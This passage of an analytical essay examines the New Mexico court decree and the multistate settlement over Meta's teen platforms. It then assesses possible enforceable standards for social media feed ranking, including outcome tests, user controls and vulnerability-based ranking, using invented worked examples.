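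Meta had argued for narrow remedies by comparing itself to a factory that pollutes the air. It said a court may order the factory to stop the emissions and repair the damage, but should not close it, interfere with what it makes, or make its owner pay for unrelated illnesses. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating Meta's platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

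On 6 August Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to abate the nuisance, in addition to the $375 million in penalties. Of the fund, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million is for screening, and the rest is for prevention, referrals and administration. The state had proposed a 15-year programme. He allowed five years, because a longer programme would pay for harms that did not yet exist, and he refused to make Meta pay for new clinics.

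He also reduced the fund to reflect Meta's market share, although Meta had not offered any division of responsibility. The decree does not give the percentage. If we add up the survey's daily-use figures for the four apps, Instagram and Facebook account for 70 of the 200 points, or 35%. Market share is a sensible measure when companies sell equally dangerous products, such as the same drug. But Biedscheid had found that the platforms differ, with Instagram the worst for schools and Snapchat the main one for sexual extortion, so a share based on use could be too high or too low, though it was still fairer than charging Meta for the entire industry.

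### What the judge ordered and what he refused

Biedscheid largely adopted Meta's own proposals on compulsive use. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must:

- stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, except for urgent alerts and messages from people the user is connected to
- hide the number of likes on posts unless a parent agrees to show it
- limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

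The cap works out at three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. According to Meta's data, the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month. The cap would cut their use by at least 55 hours a month. It would not affect a teenager who watches for two hours every night between 1 and 3 a.m.

Biedscheid refused to order any change to autoplay, endless scrolling or ranking, even though he found that these features help to make Instagram hard to stop using and that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops. He gave three main reasons:

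1. These features directly affect how users see other people's posts, so an order to change them might violate the First Amendment or Section 230. Notifications and like counts have less to do with the posts themselves.
2. The whole industry uses them. An order against Meta alone could damage its business unreasonably, and only a legislature or regulator could bind its rivals.
3. The state's requests about ranking were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Granting them would be like putting the factory into receivership to reduce its pollution.

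Biedscheid instead required that new teenage users see a screen every day for their first 30 days, with advice on topics such as how a feed can lead them down a "rabbit hole" and how to reset the feed. He chose this remedy because he believed the law prevented him from ordering a safer design.

Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) reported that Torrez called the result historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do to protect children. Meta planned to appeal, according to News Radio 570 WWNC's *Meta Ordered To Pay $567M In NM Case* (2026). The five years of restrictions began with the decree, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

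### Whether the refusal was justified

The constitutional reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the decision. Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability because the state was challenging its design, not other people's posts. But when deciding the remedy, he treated some of the same design features as too closely tied to those posts for him to order changes. Whether autoplay counts as design or publishing, Section 230 should either block both liability for it and an order to switch it off by default, or block neither. He could partly defend the difference, since an order controls future speech directly and judges are rightly more cautious about that than about awarding money. Meta's liability could also have rested on notifications, like counts and poor disclosure alone.

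His caution was more justified for ranking than for autoplay, which Meta could switch off without changing which posts a teenager sees. The highest court in Massachusetts had already allowed claims over autoplay.

The competition argument is reasonable, but he applied it unevenly. The 90-hour cap also binds only Meta, and it directly limits viewing time, whereas with autoplay off a teenager could still get the next video with a tap. If Meta can survive the cap, it could probably survive the loss of autoplay. A better version of the argument concerns teenagers rather than Meta's profits. If an order made Instagram less absorbing and they moved to TikTok, they might be no better off.

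Vagueness is the most convincing of the three reasons. A judge enforces an order by punishing disobedience, so the company has to be able to tell whether it has obeyed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could rank for educational goals, ask users more often what they value, rely less on impulsive reactions, and measure value over longer periods. These are sensible goals for an engineer, but none specifies how much Meta would have to do to comply.

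Elsewhere in the decree, Biedscheid set measurable requirements for Meta's software. He barred Meta from recommending a minor's account to any adult not already connected to that minor, and required it to raise its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% by the end of the five years. The ban restricts a recommendation algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that he was granting no relief over the design of Meta's algorithms. It suggests that he might have accepted an equally clear rule about recommending posts if the state had proposed one, though recommending a person is less like publishing than recommending a video is.

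The vagueness objection also explains why the judge refused to appoint a child safety monitor. A factory monitor measures known pollutants against known limits, but the state wanted a monitor who would decide what to measure, set the limits and perhaps tell Meta what to build. Meta must instead report publicly on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if it falls short.

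### The states' settlement with Meta

Less than three weeks after the decree, Meta agreed to some of the changes Biedscheid had declined to order. Four states had taken it to trial in Oakland, California, in August. Less than ten days into the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered final judgment on 26 August (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026).

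Published totals differ. MLex and Bansal and Hendrix give $17.1 billion, while Scientific American reports roughly $12.7 billion over ten years and another $5.3 billion that depends on Meta's rivals. The terms for teenagers are stricter than New Mexico's in several respects:

| | New Mexico decree | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day unless a parent raises it |
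| Night | No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | The same, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | No change | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require this |
| Personalised feed | No change | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, and parents can require it |
| Checking | Meta reports to the court | An independent auditor reports to the states |

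A limit of two hours a day comes to about 60 hours a month, a third less than New Mexico allows, and teenagers cannot save unused hours for the weekend. Meta also promises a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. According to the California Attorney General's Office, Meta must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours.

A company can agree to changes a court might have no power to order, because it can choose not to exercise its right to free speech. A company that offers a non-personalised feed therefore does not concede the First Amendment argument that Meta (2025) made against California's feed law, though it does weaken any claim that offering one would be unworkable.

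EPIC points out that under the settlement, teenagers have to find and turn on the chronological feed or the autoplay restriction themselves unless their parents make it the default. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and should instead confront algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. Jennifer King of Stanford noted that it does not address endless scrolling. Adults get none of these protections, so the settlement would not help the woman recovering from an eating disorder.

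Enforcement is stronger than in New Mexico, at least on paper. The auditor can examine Meta's raw data and internal documents, interview staff, and take concerns directly to a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The public will see only summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, objects that parents will therefore be unable to judge the data for themselves. An auditor can also confirm that a setting exists without showing that it helps anyone. Arturo Bejar, the former Meta engineering director, wants Meta to be required to achieve results, with someone independent measuring how much harm young people experience.

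It is too early to judge compliance. The deadlines run from 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta has four months, until late December 2026, to introduce the chronological feed, and six months, until late February 2027, to make most other changes. It has a year to meet the required accuracy in telling children under 13, teenagers and adults apart. Every other protection depends on this accuracy, since a 15-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult will get an adult's feed.

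PPC Land also reports that Meta admits no wrongdoing and that a clause in the agreement prevents it from establishing a standard of care or serving as precedent in states that did not join or in other countries. This clause matters to the individuals and school districts whose lawsuits the settlement leaves in place, because they would like to argue that a reasonable company does what Meta has agreed to do. American courts usually exclude settlements and later safety improvements as proof of fault, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them. But if a company denies that a precaution was feasible, a claimant can often use a later improvement to show that it was. The changes Meta agreed to may therefore make some of its future defences harder to believe.

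### The terms that depend on rivals

If rivals take on equivalent obligations, Meta must pay the remaining money, cut its daily limit for teenagers to one hour, and extend the night-time block to 10 p.m. through 7 a.m. Bansal and Hendrix name the rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, while AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* ties the $5.3 billion to TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube. Rivals can become bound through their own settlements, legislation, or verified voluntary compliance.

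A company that a court orders to limit teenagers' use of its app might want its rivals to set limits too. In an invented example, two companies each earn $10 million from teenagers when neither limits their use, and $8 million when both do. If only one sets a limit, some of its users move to the other, so it earns $5 million and its rival earns $12 million. Neither will choose to set a limit alone. If a court orders one of them to set a limit, that company earns $3 million more if its rival does the same, but the rival loses $4 million by doing so.

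Within hours of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. Meta's motives are more complicated than those in the example, because it would have to pay more and accept tighter limits if its rivals agreed. The example describes the rivals more accurately. Clay Calvert of AEI told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement offers Google and TikTok a way to avoid state lawsuits, but that they may object to the design changes or the price of about $5.3 billion. They are unlikely to accept unless they expect a trial or a new law to leave them worse off.

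The arrangement gives the states a $5.3 billion incentive to pursue the other companies. It also discourages them from offering a rival an easier deal, because a state that did so would have to give Meta the same terms. The condition that the whole industry has adopted the rules can lapse if a new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who use it for 30 minutes a day over four months. This protects Meta from an unregulated newcomer, but teenagers could lose the stricter limits just as a new app becomes popular with them.

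### Whether money changes what a feed maximises

Suppose that ranking teenagers' feeds for engagement earns a platform $300 million a year more than ranking them by what teenagers say they value, and a court fines it $1 billion for the past five years (these numbers are invented). The company owes that fine whichever ranking it uses next year, so it has a financial reason to change only if the expected cost of further fines for keeping the old ranking exceeds the extra $300 million a year. If it expects a one-in-five chance of another $1 billion fine each year, the expected cost is $200 million, and engagement ranking is still more profitable. If the chance is two in five, the expected cost rises to $400 million, and changing the ranking becomes more profitable.

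The company must also believe that a different ranking would reduce the risk. New Mexico's penalties give it little reason to think so, because the jury imposed them for misleading users. Meta owes the fund $567 million whether teenagers' late-night use rises or falls. The guaranteed part of the states' settlement is about $1.3 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue of roughly $164 billion. AEI reports criticism that this is too little for a company of Meta's size. A larger fixed sum would punish Meta more and pay for more treatment, but it would not make a safer ranking more profitable.

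The threat of having to pay has had more effect than the payments themselves are likely to have. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement proves "the prospect of paying real money works". After resisting for years, Meta agreed to broad design changes in the middle of a trial, which supports Steyer's view, though pending legislation in California may also have influenced the company. Thousands of individual claims remain, and new users can bring more, so Meta could still have to pay for how it behaves. But K.G.M.'s jurors could not hold a company liable for recommending other people's posts. As long as courts keep that rule, companies will be liable mostly for notifications, autoplay and missing warnings, and a company could reduce its legal risk without changing its ranking weights.

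A time limit changes the company's incentives more directly. Once a teenager has used her two hours, the company can't get more of her time that day by making the feed harder to leave. It still benefits from getting her to use the full two hours and come back the next day. For the many teenagers who never reach the limit, the company's incentive is unchanged, and a diet video that holds their attention can still rank first.

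The European Commission got the TikTok Lite rewards removed without imposing a fine because it could identify a single feature to remove. To change a ranking objective, a court would have to specify the result it wanted and how to measure it, and New Mexico had not given Judge Biedscheid a proposal that did either.

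## What standard of care could be written down and checked

Judge Biedscheid refused New Mexico's requests about ranking because they were too vague to enforce. Under a usable standard, engineers can tell whether a design complies, outsiders can check, and the company can't easily comply without making its users better off. Proposals differ in whether they regulate what the feed maximises, the controls users get, how the company makes decisions, or how much harm results.

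### Limits on what the feed maximises

Arvind Narayanan, who had testified that Meta could rely less on impulsive reactions, was one of 16 specialists brought together by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, to propose rules for feeds. Their report, *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), advises platforms to rank for "long-term value to users", meaning what people want when they stop to think and look ahead. A platform could ask users directly, or survey some of them and predict how the rest would answer.

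Under the group's proposals for American law, a platform would have to offer everyone at least one feed of this kind and make it the default for minors. A platform that did not know enough about what minors value in the long term would have to give them a non-personalised feed. Because platforms profit from personalisation, this would give them a reason to learn what minors value. Outside the United States, the group would make a feed based on long-term value the default for adults too.

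The group lets each platform choose how to measure long-term value, which a company could easily abuse. Moehring and colleagues count daily use among the possible measures, so a company could go on maximising visits and call them long-term value. Jonathan Stray, a member of the group, argues in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Tech Policy Press) that someone who returns for months or years is getting something out of a product. That may be true, but in the two-selves model a user returns whether she gains a lot or almost nothing. A stricter rule would follow another part of the group's advice and require predictions of long-term value to rest on wishes users have explicitly expressed. Ekstrand and colleagues would go further and have users help decide what the system is for and how to judge it.

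To check what a feed maximises, outsiders need to know its weights. The raw numbers can mislead, because a company that measures watching in seconds instead of minutes can divide the weight by 60 without changing the order of any posts. Moehring and colleagues would therefore multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the prediction. The weights below come from the worked example of the diet video, and the standard deviations are invented:

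| Prediction | Weight | Standard deviation | Influence on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch to the end | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Like | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Watching has more than twice the influence of comments on the ranking, even though comments have five times the weight, because the chance of a comment is low for almost every post.

To protect trade secrets, the group would have platforms publish only the overall distribution of these figures and which quarter of the list each one falls in. This may hide too much. Halving the weight on watching took the diet video off the top of the feed, but watching would still have the largest influence of the three, at 0.25, so it might stay in the top quarter.

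A regulator with access to the exact figures could enforce a limit, for example that watching account for no more than 30% of the total influence. In the table it accounts for 59%, so the company would have to cut the weight on watching from 2 to 0.6. The company could respond by adding separate predictions that closely track watching, such as whether someone turns on the sound, so the limit would have to cover all passive signals together. Deliberate signals are not always better, though. Moehring and colleagues consider a long comment a strong sign of what a user wants, but divisive posts attract comments too.

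The group would also make companies publish the measures they use to judge the teams that design feeds. If a team is judged only on engagement, its engineers have little reason to pursue anything else, whatever the company's policy says. An auditor would need to see the targets staff actually work to, because a company could publish different ones.

### Controls and default settings

Under the group's proposals, users could also say which kinds of posts they want to see or block, and the platform would have to comply. The woman recovering from an eating disorder could block dieting videos without explaining why.

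Such controls often fail in practice. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, for 7,601 people who had tapped "Do not recommend" or "Report" on at least one video. About 8% of them were later shown a video they had already flagged. Sixty percent flagged fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw.

An outsider can check whether a user control works by running pairs of test accounts that behave alike, except that one account in each pair blocks dieting videos. A rule might require that account to receive at least 90% fewer of them than the other over the next month. The law would have to permit such tests, because platforms' terms of service usually forbid them.

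A company could comply and still discourage people from using the control, by hiding it deep in a menu or making the alternative feed unpleasant. Moehring and colleagues fear that if the only alternative the law requires is a chronological feed, people will try it, dislike it and switch back, and the company will say users prefer engagement ranking. They suggest offering choices when people sign up and after major changes to the feed. But default settings will still affect more people than optional ones.

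### A guaranteed limit on unwanted recommendations

De Toni and colleagues also offer a way to promise users a specific result. With conformal risk control, a company can keep the average share of unwanted recommendations below a limit chosen in advance, such as 1%. It works as follows:

1. The company takes records from a sample of users, showing which recommendations they flagged. It must not have used these records to train its ranking.
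2. It tries different minimum scores. Raising the minimum removes more of the videos about which the system is least confident.
3. For each minimum, it calculates the average share of flagged videos among those that would remain in each person's recommendations.
4. It adopts the lowest minimum that satisfies the following inequality, and applies it to everyone.

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × r + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

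Here n is the number of people in the sample, r is the average share of flagged videos and α is the promised limit. The second term is a safety margin for small samples. With 999 people and a limit of 1%, r can be at most about 0.9%. With 99 people, the margin uses up the entire 1%, so the sample must contain no flagged videos.

The guarantee holds for any ranking model, provided that new users resemble the sample and that raising the minimum score never increases the share of unwanted videos. Removing videos can leave the feed too short, so De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos the person has already watched without flagging. In their test on 5,657 Kuaishou users, the guarantee failed when they reused any unflagged video, because people sometimes flagged a video only the second time they saw it. When they reused only videos that the person had watched for some time on first viewing,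 unwanted videos fell by at least as much as promised. But recommendations became less accurate, and the system could guarantee no unwanted videos only by removing or replacing everything.

The great advantage of this as a standard of care is that an auditor can check the number on a fresh sample. One serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only the average across users. If 95% of people receive no unwanted videos and the other 5% find that a fifth of their feed is unwanted, the average is still 1%. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a separate minimum for each person who has left enough feedback, but few people have.

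The other weakness is that people do not flag everything that harms them. The woman in the example watches diet videos to the end and rarely flags one, so the method would treat her feed as almost perfectly safe. A company could also meet its promise by making the flag button harder to find. Because the method can limit other measures of risk, a regulator could prevent this by replacing users' flags with the judgments of independent raters, for instance on whether a video promotes disordered eating.

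### Rules about how a company makes decisions

A process duty governs what a company does before and after it changes a feed. Large platforms may run thousands of experiments a year, many lasting only days or weeks, and could use the same procedure to measure harm alongside engagement. A rule might read: "Before giving a ranking change to more than 5% of users, the company must test it on a random sample for eight weeks, measure late-night use and regret as well as engagement, and record who approved the change and why."

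An auditor could pick 50 changes at random from the company's software records and ask for the test and the decision behind each. If any test or decision was missing, the company would have broken the rule, and nobody would need to prove that a user had become ill. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for companies that lose or settle a lawsuit. Researchers appointed by the court would see a list of the company's experiments, their effects on measures of harm, and the goals the company had set its teams.

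In the earlier example, a duty to investigate signs of harm would have required the company to look into the 200,000 late-night viewers' repeated attempts to leave before it tried giving their viewing more weight in the ranking.

Companies could avoid a testing rule by splitting a big change into many, each with an effect too small to notice. Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, suggest testing a whole quarter's changes together against the previous version. This would also let a company make one feature slightly worse if it improved another.

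Even an honest test can mislead if it ends too soon. A company that tests for two weeks may reject changes that would make people more satisfied over a year, because those changes may reduce use of the app at first. Companies should also test protective measures, because the sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied increased late-night use.

A company could also test carefully, find that a change harms some people, and launch it anyway. A process duty alone would not prevent that, but a jury could take the figures for the Hand formula from the company's own records. This would improve on many of today's risk assessments, which let companies describe a danger without measuring it.

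### Limits on measured harm

An outcome duty limits the harm but lets the company choose the design. Lubin and Gilbert would let platforms keep maximising engagement as long as measures of their users' health did not get worse. They suggest short questionnaires that doctors already use, such as a two-question test for depression and a five-question test for eating disorders. Companies would report results separately for groups at particular risk, because an average across all users can hide harm to them. New Mexico's judge compared Meta with a polluting factory, and under this proposal the harm would be measured and limited like a pollutant.

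A standard should count the people harmed rather than the harmful views, because the two measures can give very different results. According to Lubin and colleagues, Facebook reported that only 0.08% of views were of posts that broke its rules on bullying, while 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds said in a survey that they had been bullied in the past week. Both figures could be right, since a teenager who sees 2,000 posts a week would see, on average, one or two that broke the rules, and one may be enough to harm them.

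It should also compare people over the same period. If a rule required harm to fall each year, a company might fail because of a pandemic or pass because schools had hired more counsellors. Lubin and colleagues would instead have the company withhold all new changes from a random group of users, usually for six or twelve months, and compare them with everyone else. Moehring and colleagues would require at least a year, with exceptions for changes meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as the worsening of an eating disorder.

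A group like this shows whether the past year's changes made the feed worse. If the feed was already harmful when the year began, both groups will suffer equally and the company will pass the test. To measure the harm from engagement ranking itself, the company has to give one group a feed without it. This is feasible, since Twitter once kept a group of users without personalised feeds for years.

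### A worked outcome test

Suppose 5% of a platform's users have had an eating disorder in the past five years (all numbers in this example are invented). Researchers randomly assign volunteers from this group to either the usual engagement-ranked feed or one that ranks posts by what people say they value. A year later, 10% of those with the usual feed have needed treatment again, compared with 8% of those with the alternative. Among the platform's other users, 1% need treatment whichever feed they have.

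The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates in the two groups. The factor of 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two rates are equal.

| Whom the study covers | Harm rate with engagement ranking | Harm rate without it | People needed in each group |
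|---|---|---|---|
| People with a recent eating disorder | 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| All users | 1.45% | 1.35% | 217,000 |

A study of all users needs nearly 70 times as many people as a study of vulnerable users to detect the same harm, because most users are unaffected. Lubin and colleagues therefore want to recruit extra people from the groups at greatest risk, including the 1% who use a platform most. Even the study of vulnerable users needs 12,800 volunteers at the start if half drop out, and researchers would have to question about 256,000 users to find them. A platform with 10 million users could manage that, but a small forum could not. Lubin and Gilbert accept that many vulnerable groups will be too small to measure.

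The wording of the pass mark matters as much as the size of the study. If a company fails only when researchers find a statistically significant difference, it benefits from running a poor study. With 500 people in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of nearly 2 percentage points, so the study would probably miss the real difference. A better rule would require the company to show, with 95% confidence, that its ranking does not raise the harm rate by more than 1 point. A company with a harmless ranking would then need about 14,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing, so it would have a reason to run a large study.

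The result could also determine what the company pays. With 500,000 vulnerable users, a difference of 2 percentage points means 10,000 extra cases a year. If each case costs $20,000, the company would owe $200 million for every year it kept the ranking, and nothing once it had removed the difference. Unlike a fixed fine, this would give the company a financial reason to make the ranking safer.

A company could still try to influence the result. Moehring and colleagues warn that it could neglect the software serving the comparison group to make its usual feed look better than it is. It could also drive away struggling users and then leave them out of the figures. To prevent this, researchers should follow everyone assigned to a group, including people who delete the app. Lubin and colleagues propose that outside researchers recruit their own users and ask them the same questions, to check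 whether the company's figures look too good.

Even a well-run test will miss some harm. Creators design videos to succeed under engagement ranking, and both groups see those videos. Friends may also send a girl in the comparison group what their own feeds recommended. The test therefore probably understates the benefit of changing the ranking for everyone.

It also matters who runs such a test. Three of the people who wrote Lubin and colleagues' proposal had been retained as experts by an attorney general, including Zachary Ward, who produced the disputed New Mexico estimate. That does not make the proposal wrong, but a court would do better to appoint researchers who have not worked for either side.

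### Ranking posts by how vulnerable a user seems

A company could also try to protect vulnerable users individually. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, present RankAid, a method that adjusts an existing ranking for people who may be suicidal. It gives each item this score:

score = r − α × v × ρ + β × v × τ

Here r is the original prediction that the user will want the item, and v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 (stable) to 1 (in an extreme crisis). The item's potential to do harm is ρ, and its potential to calm or comfort is τ, both from 0 to 1. The weights α and β set how strongly the system intervenes. Any score below zero becomes zero. If v is 0, the ranking does not change.

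Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested the method in a simulation using MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings. They told a language model to act as a psychologist and estimate the risk and therapeutic value of about 3,900 films from a summary of each. *Toy Story* scored 0.85 for therapeutic value, and *Copycat*, a thriller, scored 0.70 for risk. They then raised every simulated user's vulnerability from 0 to 1, with both weights set to 0.2.

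| Vulnerability | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

The accuracy score measures how well the ranking matches the ratings people gave. It fell by about a third, though Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call the decline slight. That might be acceptable for keeping someone safe in a crisis, but it would be a large loss for a person the system had wrongly judged suicidal.

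The simulation shows that the formula does what its designers intended, but not that it helps anyone. No vulnerable people took part, and the researchers didn't test whether cheerful films calm people who are thinking about suicide. They counted harmful films using labels from the same language model whose risk estimates the formula penalises, so the formula was almost certain to score well.

The result also depends on the weights. With weights of 0.2 each, the formula can change the gap between two items by at most 0.4, so a harmful video that leads by more than that would stay ahead even in the worst crisis. Feeds are good at finding such videos. A written standard would have to specify the weights or, better, the result they must achieve.

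The number v is the hardest to obtain. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues assume that another system supplies it, for instance by analysing what a person writes. A company would then have to judge each user's mental state.

### Whether to identify vulnerable users or protect everyone

To protect only vulnerable users, a company has to identify them, which means inferring facts that many of them have told nobody. The inference will often be wrong. Suppose 20,000 of a platform's 1 million users have an eating disorder, and its software correctly identifies 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else (the numbers are invented). The software would find 16,000 people with the disorder, miss 4,000, and wrongly flag 49,000, so about three quarters of the people it flagged would not have the disorder.

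Companies' systems already detect some of these patterns, and forbidding a company to use them for protection would not remove them from its systems. But a label such as "probable eating disorder" is more dangerous than an unnamed number inside a model, because a hacker could steal it, a court could demand it, or an advertiser could profit from it. The feed itself might also reveal the problem, since a parent or friend who saw a teenager's videos suddenly turn to recovery and hope might guess why.

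A company could also use the same score to exploit people, as it did with the late-night viewers. If the law permits companies to estimate vulnerability, it should forbid them from using the estimate to advertise or increase engagement, and an auditor should trace which systems receive the estimate.

Alternatively, a platform could make the feed safer for everyone, for example by allowing no more than three videos on any one topic among 20 recommendations unless the user asks for more. This rule would cover the 4,000 people whom the software missed, and it would not require diagnosing anyone or listing harmful topics. The platform could evade it by defining topics narrowly, such as by counting fasting diaries, calorie counts and weight-loss diets as three topics. Independent raters could check for this using test accounts.

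| | Identify vulnerable users | Protect everyone by default |
|---|---|---|
| People with an eating disorder who are covered | 16,000 of 20,000 | All 20,000 |
| Other people whose feeds change | 49,000 | Up to 980,000 |
| Whether the company labels individuals | Yes | No |

Whether a protection should be on by default or require the user's agreement depends on how much it inconveniences people who do not need it. Spacing out similar videos inconveniences most of them very little, and a football fan can turn the limit off. Hiding every sad video from a million people to protect a few thousand would be much worse. Gentle measures therefore make sense as defaults, but a company should get a person's agreement before changing her feed more drastically.

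One weakness of a default is that someone who feels compelled to watch diet videos can turn it off as easily as the football fan can. The company could make the choice expire after a week and ask again at a time of day when people are less likely to be scrolling compulsively. It could ask everyone the same question, so it would not need to guess who was ill.

Researchers still need to know who is vulnerable to measure whether any of this works, but the feed can run without that information. In the outcome test, volunteers agree to take part and tell researchers about their illness. The researchers can then publish rates for the whole group, which the company can use to choose a default for everyone. Lubin and colleagues would likewise give researchers access only to the individual records they need for an audit, and keep those records on the company's own systems. They acknowledge that universities'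 ethical rules may not fit experiments that platforms run without asking each user. Asking first seems the least a company should do when it studies people with eating disorders.
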